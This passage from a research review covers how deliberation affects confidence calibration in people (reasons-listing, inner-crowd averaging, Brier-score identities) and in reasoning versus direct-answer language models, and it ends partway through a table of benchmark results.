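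Researchers also disagree about how much of a person's confidence forms after the choice. Green and Rahnev (2025), in *Visual confidence is an online process*, contrast models that base confidence only on information arriving after the choice with models in which confidence and the decision form together. Hellmann (2023) describes a compromise in which evidence keeps accumulating after the choice while the person separately estimates how reliable the stimulus is. In two experiments on visual judgments, this was the only model tested that fitted choices, confidence and response times together acceptably well.

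### How a biased total changes the result

The model can also produce overconfidence. Navajas, Bahrami and Latham, in *Post-decisional accounts of biases in confidence*, point out that more time makes confidence more accurate only if people keep collecting evidence without bias. If they give extra weight to evidence for the option they chose, confidence rises whether or not the choice was right. If the stimulus disappears and memory of it fades, confidence can instead fall for right and wrong answers alike, which leads to underconfidence.

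In the dots example, suppose a bias adds 3 units per second to whichever side the person has chosen. After two seconds, the average support is 20 instead of 14 for a right answer, and 12 instead of 6 for a wrong one. A person who chose wrongly is now more confident than when they chose, but the gap between right and wrong answers is still 8 units, as it was without the bias.

So the same person can become both more overconfident and better at ranking their answers. The two findings conflict partly because they use different measures. Oskamp compared confidence with accuracy, whereas Yu and colleagues compared confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones. They argue that better resolution contradicts the idea that people seek confirming evidence, but in this simple version of the model, better resolution is compatible with some bias. The fall in confidence in wrong answers is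 better evidence for their view, because it means any bias was too weak to cancel the evidence against those answers.

### Writing down reasons for and against

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested whether people are overconfident because they neglect evidence against their own answer. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability between 0.5 and 1 that their answer was right.

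In the first experiment, people answered ten questions normally. For ten more, before choosing between the two options, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option and rated how strong each reason was. They spent about three minutes on each question. In the second experiment, people answered 30 questions normally. For another 30, they chose an answer, then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each, before giving their confidence.

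The table compares each group's results with and without the extra task. The calibration index is like ECE but averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so lower is again better.

| Extra task | People | Overconfidence gap (points) | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options | 68 | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 66 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
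| One contradicting reason | 55 | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

The full list of reasons nearly removed the overconfidence. Mean confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. The gap between them therefore narrowed mostly because of more correct answers, although the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant by itself. The Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209.

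Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference. Koriat and colleagues infer that people already think of such reasons when asked how sure they are. The people who wrote supporting reasons also did extra work, so effort alone can't explain why the other tasks helped. Practice doesn't seem to explain it either, since calibration didn't improve steadily over successive sets of questions.

The evidence that writing a single contradicting reason improves calibration is weaker than a short summary of the experiment would suggest. The calibration index fell by 0.006 both for people who wrote a contradicting reason and for people who wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason, but the change was statistically significant only in the first group. Calibration didn't improve among another 44 people who gave a reason for each option before choosing. The researchers noticed that when people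 wrote both a supporting and a contradicting reason, the contradicting one often only qualified the supporting one. Writing "I think I remember this from school, but I may be misremembering" adds very little evidence for the other option.

People also found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers removed 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. (The improvement remained significant with those people included.)

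In the first experiment, people's confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they listed for the chosen option and at 0.39 with the strength of the first reason against the rejected one. Its correlation with the strength of contradicting reasons was about zero, which seems odd if contradicting reasons are what improved calibration. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for such reasons lowers people's confidence in general, but that people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers they are surest of. If so, looking for contradicting reasons corrects people's overall level of confidence more than how they rank their answers by confidence. The results of the first experiment fit this explanation, since resolution also improved, but not significantly.

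A similar exercise reduces hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one would have predicted it. Koriat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which telling people to work harder, or warning them about the bias, did not reduce it. Having people write briefly how they would have explained the opposite outcome reduced it greatly.

### When most of what comes to mind is wrong

Listing reasons helps only if useful ones come to mind. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) describes how confidence could form when people can rely only on memory. To answer a question with two options, a person retrieves a sample of considerations, such as facts, associations and hunches, and chooses the answer the sample favours. Confidence depends on how consistently the sample favours that answer. Koriat compares this to a statistical test on a sample from a population,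 where confidence represents the person's estimate of how likely a new sample is to lead to the same choice. Koriat adds that the amount of information that comes to mind also affects confidence, much as sample size affects a statistical test.

In an invented example, a person answers questions by drawing considerations at random from memory and going with the majority. On an ordinary question, 70% of the considerations in memory favour the right answer, while on a deceptive question only 30% do. The person draws five considerations in a short deliberation and fifteen in a long one.

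| | Ordinary question | Deceptive question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer, 5 considerations | 84% | 16% |
| Chance of a right answer, 15 considerations | 95% | 5% |
| Chance that a new sample of 5 gives the same choice | 73% | 73% |
| Chance that a new sample of 15 gives the same choice | 90% | 90% |

If a person's confidence matches their chance of making the same choice again, thinking longer raises it from 73% to 90% on both questions. Accuracy also rises on the ordinary question, but it falls on the deceptive one. The person can't tell from their own sample which kind of question it is.

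With five considerations on the ordinary question, an average of 77% support the chosen answer when it is right and 64% when it is wrong. On the deceptive question these figures are reversed, so a person who feels unusually sure there is especially likely to be wrong.

Questions about US state capitals are similar to this example. Many people assume that a state's capital is its best-known city, which is wrong for states such as Pennsylvania, whose capital is Harrisburg, not Philadelphia. People's confidence predicts their accuracy for states whose largest city is the capital, but hardly at all for the other 33.

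In memory for sentences, the relationship between confidence and accuracy can fully reverse. In *Processes leading to confidence and accuracy in sentence recognition* (2006), some test sentences had a word that could be replaced with a synonym, so people who remembered only the gist could make a mistake. High confidence went with high accuracy on ordinary sentences but with low accuracy on these deceptive ones.

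Koriat (2024) concludes that confidence tracks the reliability of a choice and not its accuracy, at least not directly. A reliable choice is one that the person would make again. Reliability is a reasonable substitute for accuracy in areas where most of what people have learned is correct, which may be why confidence is useful in everyday life. Koriat's conclusion also implies that repeatedly returning to the same answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

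### What people do with the extra time

The two models differ mainly in where the later evidence comes from. Someone who keeps watching moving dots gets evidence that favours the correct answer on average, whatever they have already answered. Someone who searches their memory may find mostly errors, and then the drift in the first model is toward the wrong answer and waiting makes confidence less accurate. Someone who only reviews the arguments for an answer they have already chosen collects no independent evidence.

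What people think about therefore seems to matter more than how long they think. The best support comes from the two experiments that most directly varied what people thought about. Moran and colleagues changed whether people could still see the stimulus, and Koriat and colleagues had people write reasons for or against their answer. The delay experiments and the syllogism experiments are harder to compare because they differ in the task and the measure of confidence, as well as in what people could learn from the extra time.

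New information makes confidence more accurate only if it bears on the question and people are willing to count it against their answer. Oskamp's participants received plenty of new information, but their confidence didn't become more accurate. After reading the first instalment of a life history, a person may already have a theory of the man and fit later details into it. People had much less opportunity to do this in the studies where delay made confidence more accurate. The decisions that Navajas and colleagues discuss, such as judgments about a cloud of dots, took between about half a second and a few seconds.

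## When is the average of one person's repeated judgments better than the last one?

Someone who answers a question, thinks again and answers differently can keep either answer or average the two. Averaging different people's judgments is known to work well. In 1906, Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at a livestock show, and their mean was within a pound of the true figure (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*). Some visitors guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled. Psychologists call several judgments by one person an inner crowd, and they have tested how well averaging those judgments works.

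### What averaging removes

Suppose many people each estimate a percentage twice. They share some misconception, so their estimates are off by b on average. Individual errors vary around b with variance s², and the errors in one person's two estimates have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of the two is then (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4, or s²(1 + r)/2. Adding the squared bias gives its mean squared error:

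$$\text{MSE}_2 = b^2 + \frac{s^2(1+r)}{2}$$

For n estimates by the same person it is

$$\text{MSE}_n = b^2 + s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

which approaches b² + r·s² as n grows. With b = 10 and s = 20, the results are:

| Estimates averaged | r = 0.8 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 460 | 340 |
| 10 | 428 | 212 |
| No limit | 420 | 180 |

Averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias or r·s², the part of the error that a person repeats every time. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) describes an experiment from the 1930s in which Stroop had people rank identical-looking weights by heaviness, with some people doing so up to 50 times. Nobody could remember their earlier rankings, so the errors were close to independent, and averaging one person's rankings worked as well as averaging different people's. On most questions, people remember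 what they said and why, so their errors are not close to independent.

There is also an exact result that needs no assumptions about correlation. Write x₁ to xₙ for the estimates, x̄ for their mean and θ for the truth. Each error xⱼ − θ is the sum of (xⱼ − x̄) and (x̄ − θ). Squaring and averaging makes the cross term vanish, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and this leaves

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2$$

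The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. For two estimates, that variance is a quarter of the squared distance between them, so the further apart a person's two estimates are, the more averaging them improves on picking one at random.

Averaging two estimates gives a smaller absolute error than the mean of their absolute errors only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, give the example of a true value of 100. Estimates of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is off by 15, the mean of the two errors. Estimates of 110 and 80 have errors of the same size but average to 95, which is off by only 5. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, found that many people believe the average of two judges' estimates is no more accurate than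 the average judge.

### When the second judgment should replace the first

Beating a random pick is a low bar for someone who has just thought harder, since their second judgment may well be the better one. Suppose both estimates are unbiased, the first has an error with standard deviation s₁, and deliberation shrinks that to k·s₁. The second estimate alone has a mean squared error of k²s₁², and the average has s₁²(1 + k² + 2rk)/4. The second alone wins when

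$$4k^2 < 1 + k^2 + 2rk \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3k^2 - 2rk - 1 < 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k < \frac{r+\sqrt{r^2+3}}{3}$$

| Correlation between the errors | Cut in the error's standard deviation needed for the second to beat the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 10% |

When the errors in a person's two estimates are nearly the same, averaging cancels little of the error, so the second estimate alone is better even if it is only slightly more accurate than the first. Suppose deliberation cuts the standard deviation of the error from 20 to 17. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.8, the error variance is 289 for the second estimate and 308 for the average, so the person should keep the second. If the correlation is 0.2, the variance of the average is only 206, and averaging is clearly better.

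Equal weights are a crude choice. The best weight on the first estimate is k(k − r)/(1 + k² − 2rk), which is positive only if k exceeds r. With r = 0.2 and a second estimate twice as precise as the first (k = 0.5), that weight is 14%. People rarely know k or r, so most research compares equal averaging with keeping one estimate.

A second judgment should replace the first, rather than be averaged with it, when it keeps all the evidence behind the first and weighs it properly. Suppose the first estimate is the mean of four independent and equally good pieces of evidence, and the second is the mean of those four and five more like them. Then k and r both equal √(4/9), or two thirds, and the best weight on the first estimate is zero. If the first has a mean squared error of 400, the second has 178 and the equal average has 233, because averaging counts the first four pieces twice. Averaging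 helps when the second judgment doesn't meet this condition, for example because the person forgot a relevant fact or gave too much weight to whatever came to mind last.

A bias b that both estimates share adds b² to the mean squared error of both the average and the last estimate, so it doesn't affect which is better. But if deliberation removes the bias, the average keeps half of it. In the bat-and-ball problem, a person who first thinks the ball costs 10 cents and then works out that it costs 5 would get 7.5 cents by averaging. When a person can check the answer immediately, using that answer is better than averaging.

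### The same question three weeks later

In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. In *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven, using a preregistered plan. They also recalculated the original results from the raw data. The table gives mean squared errors.

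| Study and delay | People | First guess | Second guess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, none | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, none | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average beat both guesses in every group, and beat the second guess by 12% to 27%. Second guesses were worse than first ones throughout, perhaps partly because the instructions asked for a different number, which pushes people away from the answer they think is best.

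It is less clear whether a delay between guesses helps, and Steegen and colleagues call the evidence mixed. In the original study, the average's advantage over the first guess roughly doubled with the delay, from 47 to 95. In the replication it barely changed, from 48 to 50. The delay significantly affected the average's advantage over the second guess in the replication, but not in the original study.

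The two studies look more alike under the identity above. The mean of the two guesses' squared errors, minus the squared error of their average, measures how far apart the guesses were. In both studies, people disagreed with themselves more after a three-week delay than without one. The difference was 129 versus 89 in the original and 86 versus 61 in the replication. But in the replication, the delayed second guesses were also much worse than the first ones, which removed most of the average's gain over the first guess. The replication's two groups were also recruited separately, and one was tested in a computer room and the other online, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of delay.

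### A million guesses in a casino

A much larger dataset comes from a Dutch casino chain. In the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, it invited visitors to guess how many objects were in a giant champagne glass, with a prize of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses, including those of about 60,000 people a year who guessed more than once. They measured error on a logarithmic scale because many guesses were far too high.

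In 2013 the average of a person's two guesses had a lower mean squared error (2.47) than either the first guess (3.12) or the second (2.73). Second guesses were better than first ones, unlike in the laboratory, so this is a fairer test of whether to keep only the last judgment. The typical error (the square root of these figures) fell by about 6% from the first guess to the second. The three figures imply that the errors of the two guesses had a correlation of about 0.7. With that correlation, the second guess's typical error would have had to be about 15% lower than the first guess's to beat the average. The average was also the most accurate in the other two years.

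In this study, averaging seemed to help more when players waited longer between guesses. When players entered two guesses at the same time, their errors had a correlation above 0.8, and averaging cut the squared error by 16–18% compared with a single guess. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, the correlation was about 0.5 and averaging cut the squared error by about 30%. Players chose when to guess again and could talk to each other in the meantime, so delay may not explain all of the difference.

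Averaging one person's guesses also had a limited benefit in these data. The average of ten guesses by one person was only as good as the average of first guesses from 1.6 to 2.0 different people. By the earlier formulas, unlimited guesses from one person leave an error of b² + r·s², while single guesses from T different people leave b² + s²/T, and the two are equal when T = 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, one person's unlimited guesses are therefore only as good as one guess each from two people. The same reasoning limits what a model can gain from several chains of thought that share an error. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that the limit would be 1.75 to 1.99 people if someone could wait indefinitely between guesses. They expect it to be lower in many other settings, because everyone in the casino was looking at the same glass, whereas people usually differ in what they know.

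Practice can remove the benefit of averaging one person's guesses. In experiments where people estimated how many stars had flashed on a screen, a dozen practice trials with feedback cut the squared error of their first guesses to about a fifth. After that, each person's guesses varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, although the guesses were still biased and averaging across people still helped.

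### Asking for a second estimate from different assumptions

If correlated errors are the problem, a person might do better by deliberately thinking differently the second time. Herzog and Hertwig tested this in 2009 with 101 students in Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Fifty of them then saw their first estimates again and were told to assume each one was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate. The other 51 answered again without seeing their first estimates.

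Averaging reduced the error of the first estimate by 4.1% in the group that reconsidered and by 0.3% in the group that repeated. Averaging with another participant's estimate would have reduced it by 7.1%. The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date in 13.6% of cases after reconsidering, 7.9% after repeating and 17.6% when the second estimate came from another participant. About a quarter of those who reconsidered became less accurate by averaging. The group that reconsidered was paid for the better of its two estimates, while the group that repeated was paid for a randomly chosen one. But when another 50 people repeated their estimates under the reconsidering group's incentives, averaging reduced their error by only 0.7%.

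White and Antonakis disputed the result in 2013. They pointed out that people who simply repeated the task gave the same date twice 20% of the time, compared with 1% in the other group. Herzog and Hertwig had measured each person's gain as the median over the 40 questions, and every repeated answer counted as a gain of zero. With a measure that did not depend on repeated answers, White and Antonakis found no difference between the groups.

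This could happen if, for example, one person gained 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6 years on five questions and another gained 2 years on each. The first person would have the higher mean (2.4 against 2) but the lower median (0 against 2).

In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) argue that people's reluctance to change an answer is real and should count. They concede that the advantage of this instruction depends on how accuracy is measured. Their defence seems right, because an unchanged answer brings no gain. But someone who wants to reduce their total error should care about the mean, and by that standard the 2009 experiment is weak support for the technique.

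In a larger experiment, reported in *Think Twice and Then*, Herzog and Hertwig (2014) asked 285 students 20 questions whose answers were percentages. One group answered twice, and another reconsidered its first estimates as in the earlier experiment. A third group also thought of reasons why it might be wrong before giving its first estimate. Everyone then saw both of their estimates and gave a third. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

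| Group | First | Second | Average of the two | Own final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 18.7 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Reconsidered | 18.5 | 19.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| Gave thought to reasons both times | 17.0 | 18.0 | 16.6 | 17.2 |

In each group, the second estimate was about one point worse than the first, and the average was 1.2 to 1.4 points better than the second. The average was therefore barely better than the first estimate. Reconsidering raised the gain by about two percentage points over simple repetition, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to four. Thinking of reasons before the first estimate lowered the error by about a point and a half, more than any later averaging did.

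Other ways to get a different second estimate may work better. In Herzog and Hertwig's 2009 paper, people who forecast the 2007 Swiss parliamentary election gained about as much by making a second forecast from the perspective of someone unlike themselves. Marginal Revolution's *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd* (2020) quotes a later proposal to take the view of someone one often disagrees with, which its proposers tested in five preregistered experiments with 6,425 people.

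### What people do with two estimates of their own

The last column of the table shows people's final answers when they could weigh both of their estimates, which is the closest this research comes to ordinary deliberation. In all three groups, these answers were slightly worse than the plain average. Only 4% to 11% of people usually gave their two estimates roughly equal weight, and about a fifth of final answers lay outside the range of the first two. People weighted their estimates more equally when the estimates were further apart, as if to avoid a large mistake.

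In their 2014 review, Herzog and Hertwig calculate that when people reconsidered before making a second set of estimates, even knowing which set was better overall would not have let them beat the average of the two. They would have had to pick the better estimate on each question, and people seem unable to tell when to choose one over the other.

Müller-Trede found something similar in 2011. For their final answers, about half of the participants mostly combined their two estimates, and about a quarter mostly went outside the range between them. These final answers were not significantly more accurate than the first ones. Averaging helped with years and percentages, but not with open-ended quantities such as the distance from Barcelona to Hamburg, and telling people a range that contained the answer made no difference. People may need to know something about a question before a second attempt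 can add useful information.

### Averaging probabilities

Confidence judgments follow the same identity as estimates, with the outcome c (1 or 0) in place of the truth. For n forecasts p₁ to pₙ of one event,

$$(\bar{p}-c)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (p_j-c)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (p_j-\bar{p})^2$$

so the Brier score of the mean forecast is the mean Brier score minus the variance of the forecasts. If a person says 0.9 and 0.5 and the event happens, the two scores are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. The average forecast, 0.7, scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance. When the person has switched from one answer to the other, both numbers must first refer to the same answer. Someone who is 80% sure of A and later 60% sure of B has given A 80% and then 40%, which averages to 60%.

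The average, 0.7, was not necessarily the best forecast, since 0.9 alone scored better if that was the person's considered judgment. Over many such cases, the best forecast is the one closest to the true frequency. With a first confidence of 0.5 and a later one of 0.9, the later one is better than the average if the answer is right more than 80% of the time, and the average is better if it is right less often. Averaging therefore guards against deliberation that raises confidence too far. For Oskamp's participants, averaging the first and last confidence would have cut final overconfidence from 25 points to 15.

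Averaging two well-calibrated judgments can produce an underconfident one. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and two judgments are based on independent clues that each point the right way 80% of the time. Each judgment gives 80% to the outcome its clue favours, and is perfectly calibrated. The clues agree in 68% of cases, and when they do they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68), but the average is still 80%. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct. Averaging improves the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.131 but raises the expected calibration error from 0 to about 0.10. Combining the clues correctly would give 94% when they agree and a Brier score of 0.118 overall.

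The result is different when both judgments rest on the same evidence. A person whose evidence supports 80% might say 90% one day and 70% the next because of random error. Averaging reduces that error and improves calibration. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) predicted both results in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*. They predicted that averages of independent judgments should separate true from false statements very well, and that averages of judgments that differ only by random error may be well calibrated. One person's repeated judgments usually differ only by random error.

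### Two confidence ratings from one person

In one of Ariely and colleagues' studies, 64 students estimated the probability that one American city was larger than another, then judged the same statements again later in the session. Averaging a person's own two ratings helped much less than averaging across people. The researchers thought this was because one person's ratings are similar to each other.

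Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues (2020) reanalysed these data and two other sets in *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy*. In one, 50 students compared shapes and lines in two sessions a week apart. In the other, 256 people answered 25 general-knowledge questions twice. The median correlation between a person's two confidence ratings ranged from 0.5 to 0.85. The researchers compared averaging the two ratings with keeping the higher one, on the theory that people are more often right when they are surer.

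Averaging gave a better Brier score than the first rating in every dataset, mostly by reducing over- or underconfidence. Keeping the higher rating made the score worse in all but the line task, where it made no reliable difference. In one condition of the third study, people saw their first answer and had to consider why it might be wrong. This lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.77 and probably increased the gain from averaging, though the interval for that increase just included zero.

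These results are less surprising than they look, because first and second ratings were about equally accurate in nearly all the data. In that case, the identity guarantees that the average has a better Brier score than either rating. Litvinova and colleagues also found in a simulation that averaging helped on every kind of question, but they had built the simulation so that both ratings were equally good. The simulation's result for keeping the higher rating is more informative. This was better than averaging only for questions that more than 60% of people get right, which fits Koriat's work on deceptive questions.

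In all three datasets, people rated their confidence in two separate attempts. Litvinova and colleagues point out that the situation differs when someone keeps thinking about a question after a first rating, because the second rating then draws on more evidence. They suggest keeping the second rating on questions where most people are right, and the first on questions where most are wrong. People usually can't tell which kind of question they face, so Litvinova and colleagues recommend averaging as the safer policy.

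The value of that safety depends on how common deceptive questions are. With the confidences in the earlier example, a person who draws fifteen considerations from memory would have a better Brier score than one who draws five, as long as fewer than about 24% of the questions were deceptive.

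## Do reasoning models state their confidence better than models that answer directly?

Reasoning models from 2025 mostly stated their confidence more accurately than models that answer directly, both on problems that need reasoning and on common trivia. On obscure facts, most of them were no better or somewhat worse, and they rarely answered that they didn't know. Tests of newer models mostly measure how often a model declines to answer, and on that measure thinking helps some model families and hurts others.

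### Six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

The main evidence in favour of reasoning models comes from Yoon and colleagues, who compared six of them with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of 1,000 questions. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain trivia. The other four contain mathematical and non-mathematical multiple-choice questions from two difficult collections, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The prompt told every model to reason step by step, first about the question and then about its confidence, so the non-reasoning models also wrote a short chain of thought. Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence even when told to, so the researchers inserted a sentence that made them start doing so.

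In 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model had the better calibration on every measure counted. The trivia results are the most informative. On harder problems, a model that puts 90% on everything becomes better calibrated simply by getting more answers right. A chain of thought does little for the recall of facts, so accuracy on trivia stays about the same and any change in calibration must come mostly from the confidence. These are the results on TriviaQA for four of the pairs:

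| Ordinary → reasoning | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 71.1% → 76.8% | 0.207 → 0.063 | 0.650 → 0.807 |

The Qwen3 comparison should be the best of these, because both modes use the same weights. But in the preprint, all 24 numbers for Qwen3 with thinking on, across the six datasets, are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, so one set is probably a copying mistake. Yoon and colleagues kept the count of 33 out of 36 in the abstract published in the NeurIPS proceedings. Without one of the two models with identical results, the count is 27 out of 30.

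The conclusion about Qwen3 still holds when the models choose among phrases such as "Highly likely" without seeing the matching probabilities. In separate runs of this kind, reported in an appendix, turning thinking on lowered Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA.

In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues trace this to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model tended to choose the 95% bin when its answer appeared among the options. When its answer was missing, it tended to pick the closest option and choose the 85% bin. Those two levels were enough to rank its answers fairly well, although both were much too high. The appendix contains a fourth exception not included in the count. On the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, R1-Distill had a slightly worse ECE than Qwen2.5 (0.105 against 0.094).

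The result depends more on how the models express confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain probability instead of a bin, thinking lowered ECE on NonambigQA, the harder trivia set, in only one of four pairs. ECE was 0.380 for R1-Distill and 0.374 for Qwen2.5. The reasoning models were about as overconfident on this set as the models that answered directly, but they were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with a higher AUROC in all four pairs.

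Two other findings suggest that the advantage extends beyond these few models. Yoon and colleagues found that it grew with model size. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 80 models, found that reasoning models are less overconfident when they express high confidence.

### What in the chain of thought improves confidence?

Yoon and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why the reasoning models did better. In the first, they had the models give an answer and a confidence at every tenth of the chain, then compared the results. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the chain, with a significant trend on nearly every measure. The ordinary models showed no such improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier score was best before they had written anything.

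Because the improvement happens within one model's own chain of thought, unrelated differences in training are unlikely to be the only reason the reasoning models are better calibrated. But a model cut off early is in an unfamiliar situation, and some of the later improvement may come from returning to normal conditions. The experiment also can't show which part of the text matters. More text is not enough by itself, since forcing the models to continue with the word "Wait" didn't reliably improve calibration further.

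In the second experiment, which looked at the content of R1-Distill's chains, the researchers had GPT-4.1 remove particular kinds of text, then had R1-Distill answer from the edited versions. In one example, the question is which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. The original chain starts with Denmark, goes through Sweden and Norway as alternatives, and ends with the model "fairly confident". The version without alternatives contains only an explanation of what an order is and a statement that this one belongs to Denmark and its royal family.

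| Chain of thought | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
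| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

When its chain contained no alternatives or backtracking, the model was right just as often, but its ECE was about as bad as with no chain. This is the best evidence in the study that the text itself affects confidence, since the model and the questions stayed the same. It comes from a single model on trivia questions, though, and the edits overlap. GPT-4.1 received only the part of each chain before the assessment of confidence, so the second row is probably the fairer baseline for the last two edits. The one-sided version in the example also lost its hedges ("I think", "maybe"). Removing hedges alone produced about half of the rise in ECE on both datasets, so lost hedges may explain part of the effect the researchers attribute to lost alternatives.

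Compared with that baseline, removing alternatives raised ECE by 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.15 on NonambigQA, while AUROC fell on TriviaQA and rose slightly on NonambigQA. The alternatives therefore seem to have lowered the model's confidence in general more than they helped it identify its wrong answers. This effect was even clearer for hedges. Without hedges, the model used almost only the 95% and 65% bins on TriviaQA, and it was too confident overall but better at ranking its answers.

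These results resemble those of Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, whose participants became less overconfident after writing a reason against their answer but not after writing one for it. A chain containing only support for the final answer likewise did little to lower R1-Distill's ECE. But when people listed reasons on both sides, their calibration improved mostly because they got more answers right, whereas R1-Distill's accuracy hardly changed. People also struggled to argue against their own answers even when asked, while reasoning models bring up alternatives unprompted.

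One possible explanation is that the model's stated confidence summarises what is in the chain. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) reports that forcing a model to write a long chain before answering improved its stated confidence, even on simple factual questions. A separate model that read only the chain gave similar confidences. If a chain goes back and forth between Cleisthenes and Pericles, any reader can tell that the answer is less certain than if it mentions only Cleisthenes. Koriat's theory similarly holds that people base their confidence on the consistency of what comes to mind. A model's confidence, like a person's, would then be misleading when most of what comes up is wrong.

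A reasoning chain that expresses doubt isn't necessarily more reliable. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares the reasoning behaviours in right and wrong answers to the same question. Acknowledging uncertainty was either unrelated to being right or negatively related to it. Self-correction was associated with right answers, more strongly in thinking models than in ordinary ones. Confidence that suited the reasoning behind it was among the best signs of a right answer, but thinking models showed it no more often than ordinary models. The label for this behaviour may partly measure whether the reasoning was sound, since it applied to about 95% of sound chains and less than 8% of lucky guesses.

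In their third experiment, Yoon and colleagues showed non-reasoning models three examples of R1-Distill's thinking on other trivia questions. Calibration improved in all three models, on both datasets and by every measure. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5, from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5 and from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4. GLM-4's improvement is overstated because the baseline was a two-step prompt on which it did unusually badly. Its ECE with the ordinary prompt was already 0.084.

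So a model can get some of the benefit without reasoning training. But the examples in this experiment also contained hedges and made the models write more, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of exploring alternatives. The published abstract is therefore too strong when it describes the experiment as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source of the calibration gains".

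### Reasoning problems and obscure facts

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with two kinds of reasoning models. Some were trained by distillation, which means they learned to reason by imitating long chains of reasoning that a stronger model wrote. Others were also trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers asked every model for a confidence from 0% to 100%. The table gives ECE for the larger models. AIME is competition mathematics, GPQA is graduate-level science, LiveBench consists of logic puzzles, and SimpleQA and FreshQA test factual knowledge.

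| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | R1-Distill-32B (distilled) | Skywork-32B (reinforcement learning) | DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 | 0.570 | 0.136 |
| GPQA | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 | 0.354 | 0.082 |
| LiveBench | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.389 | 0.081 |
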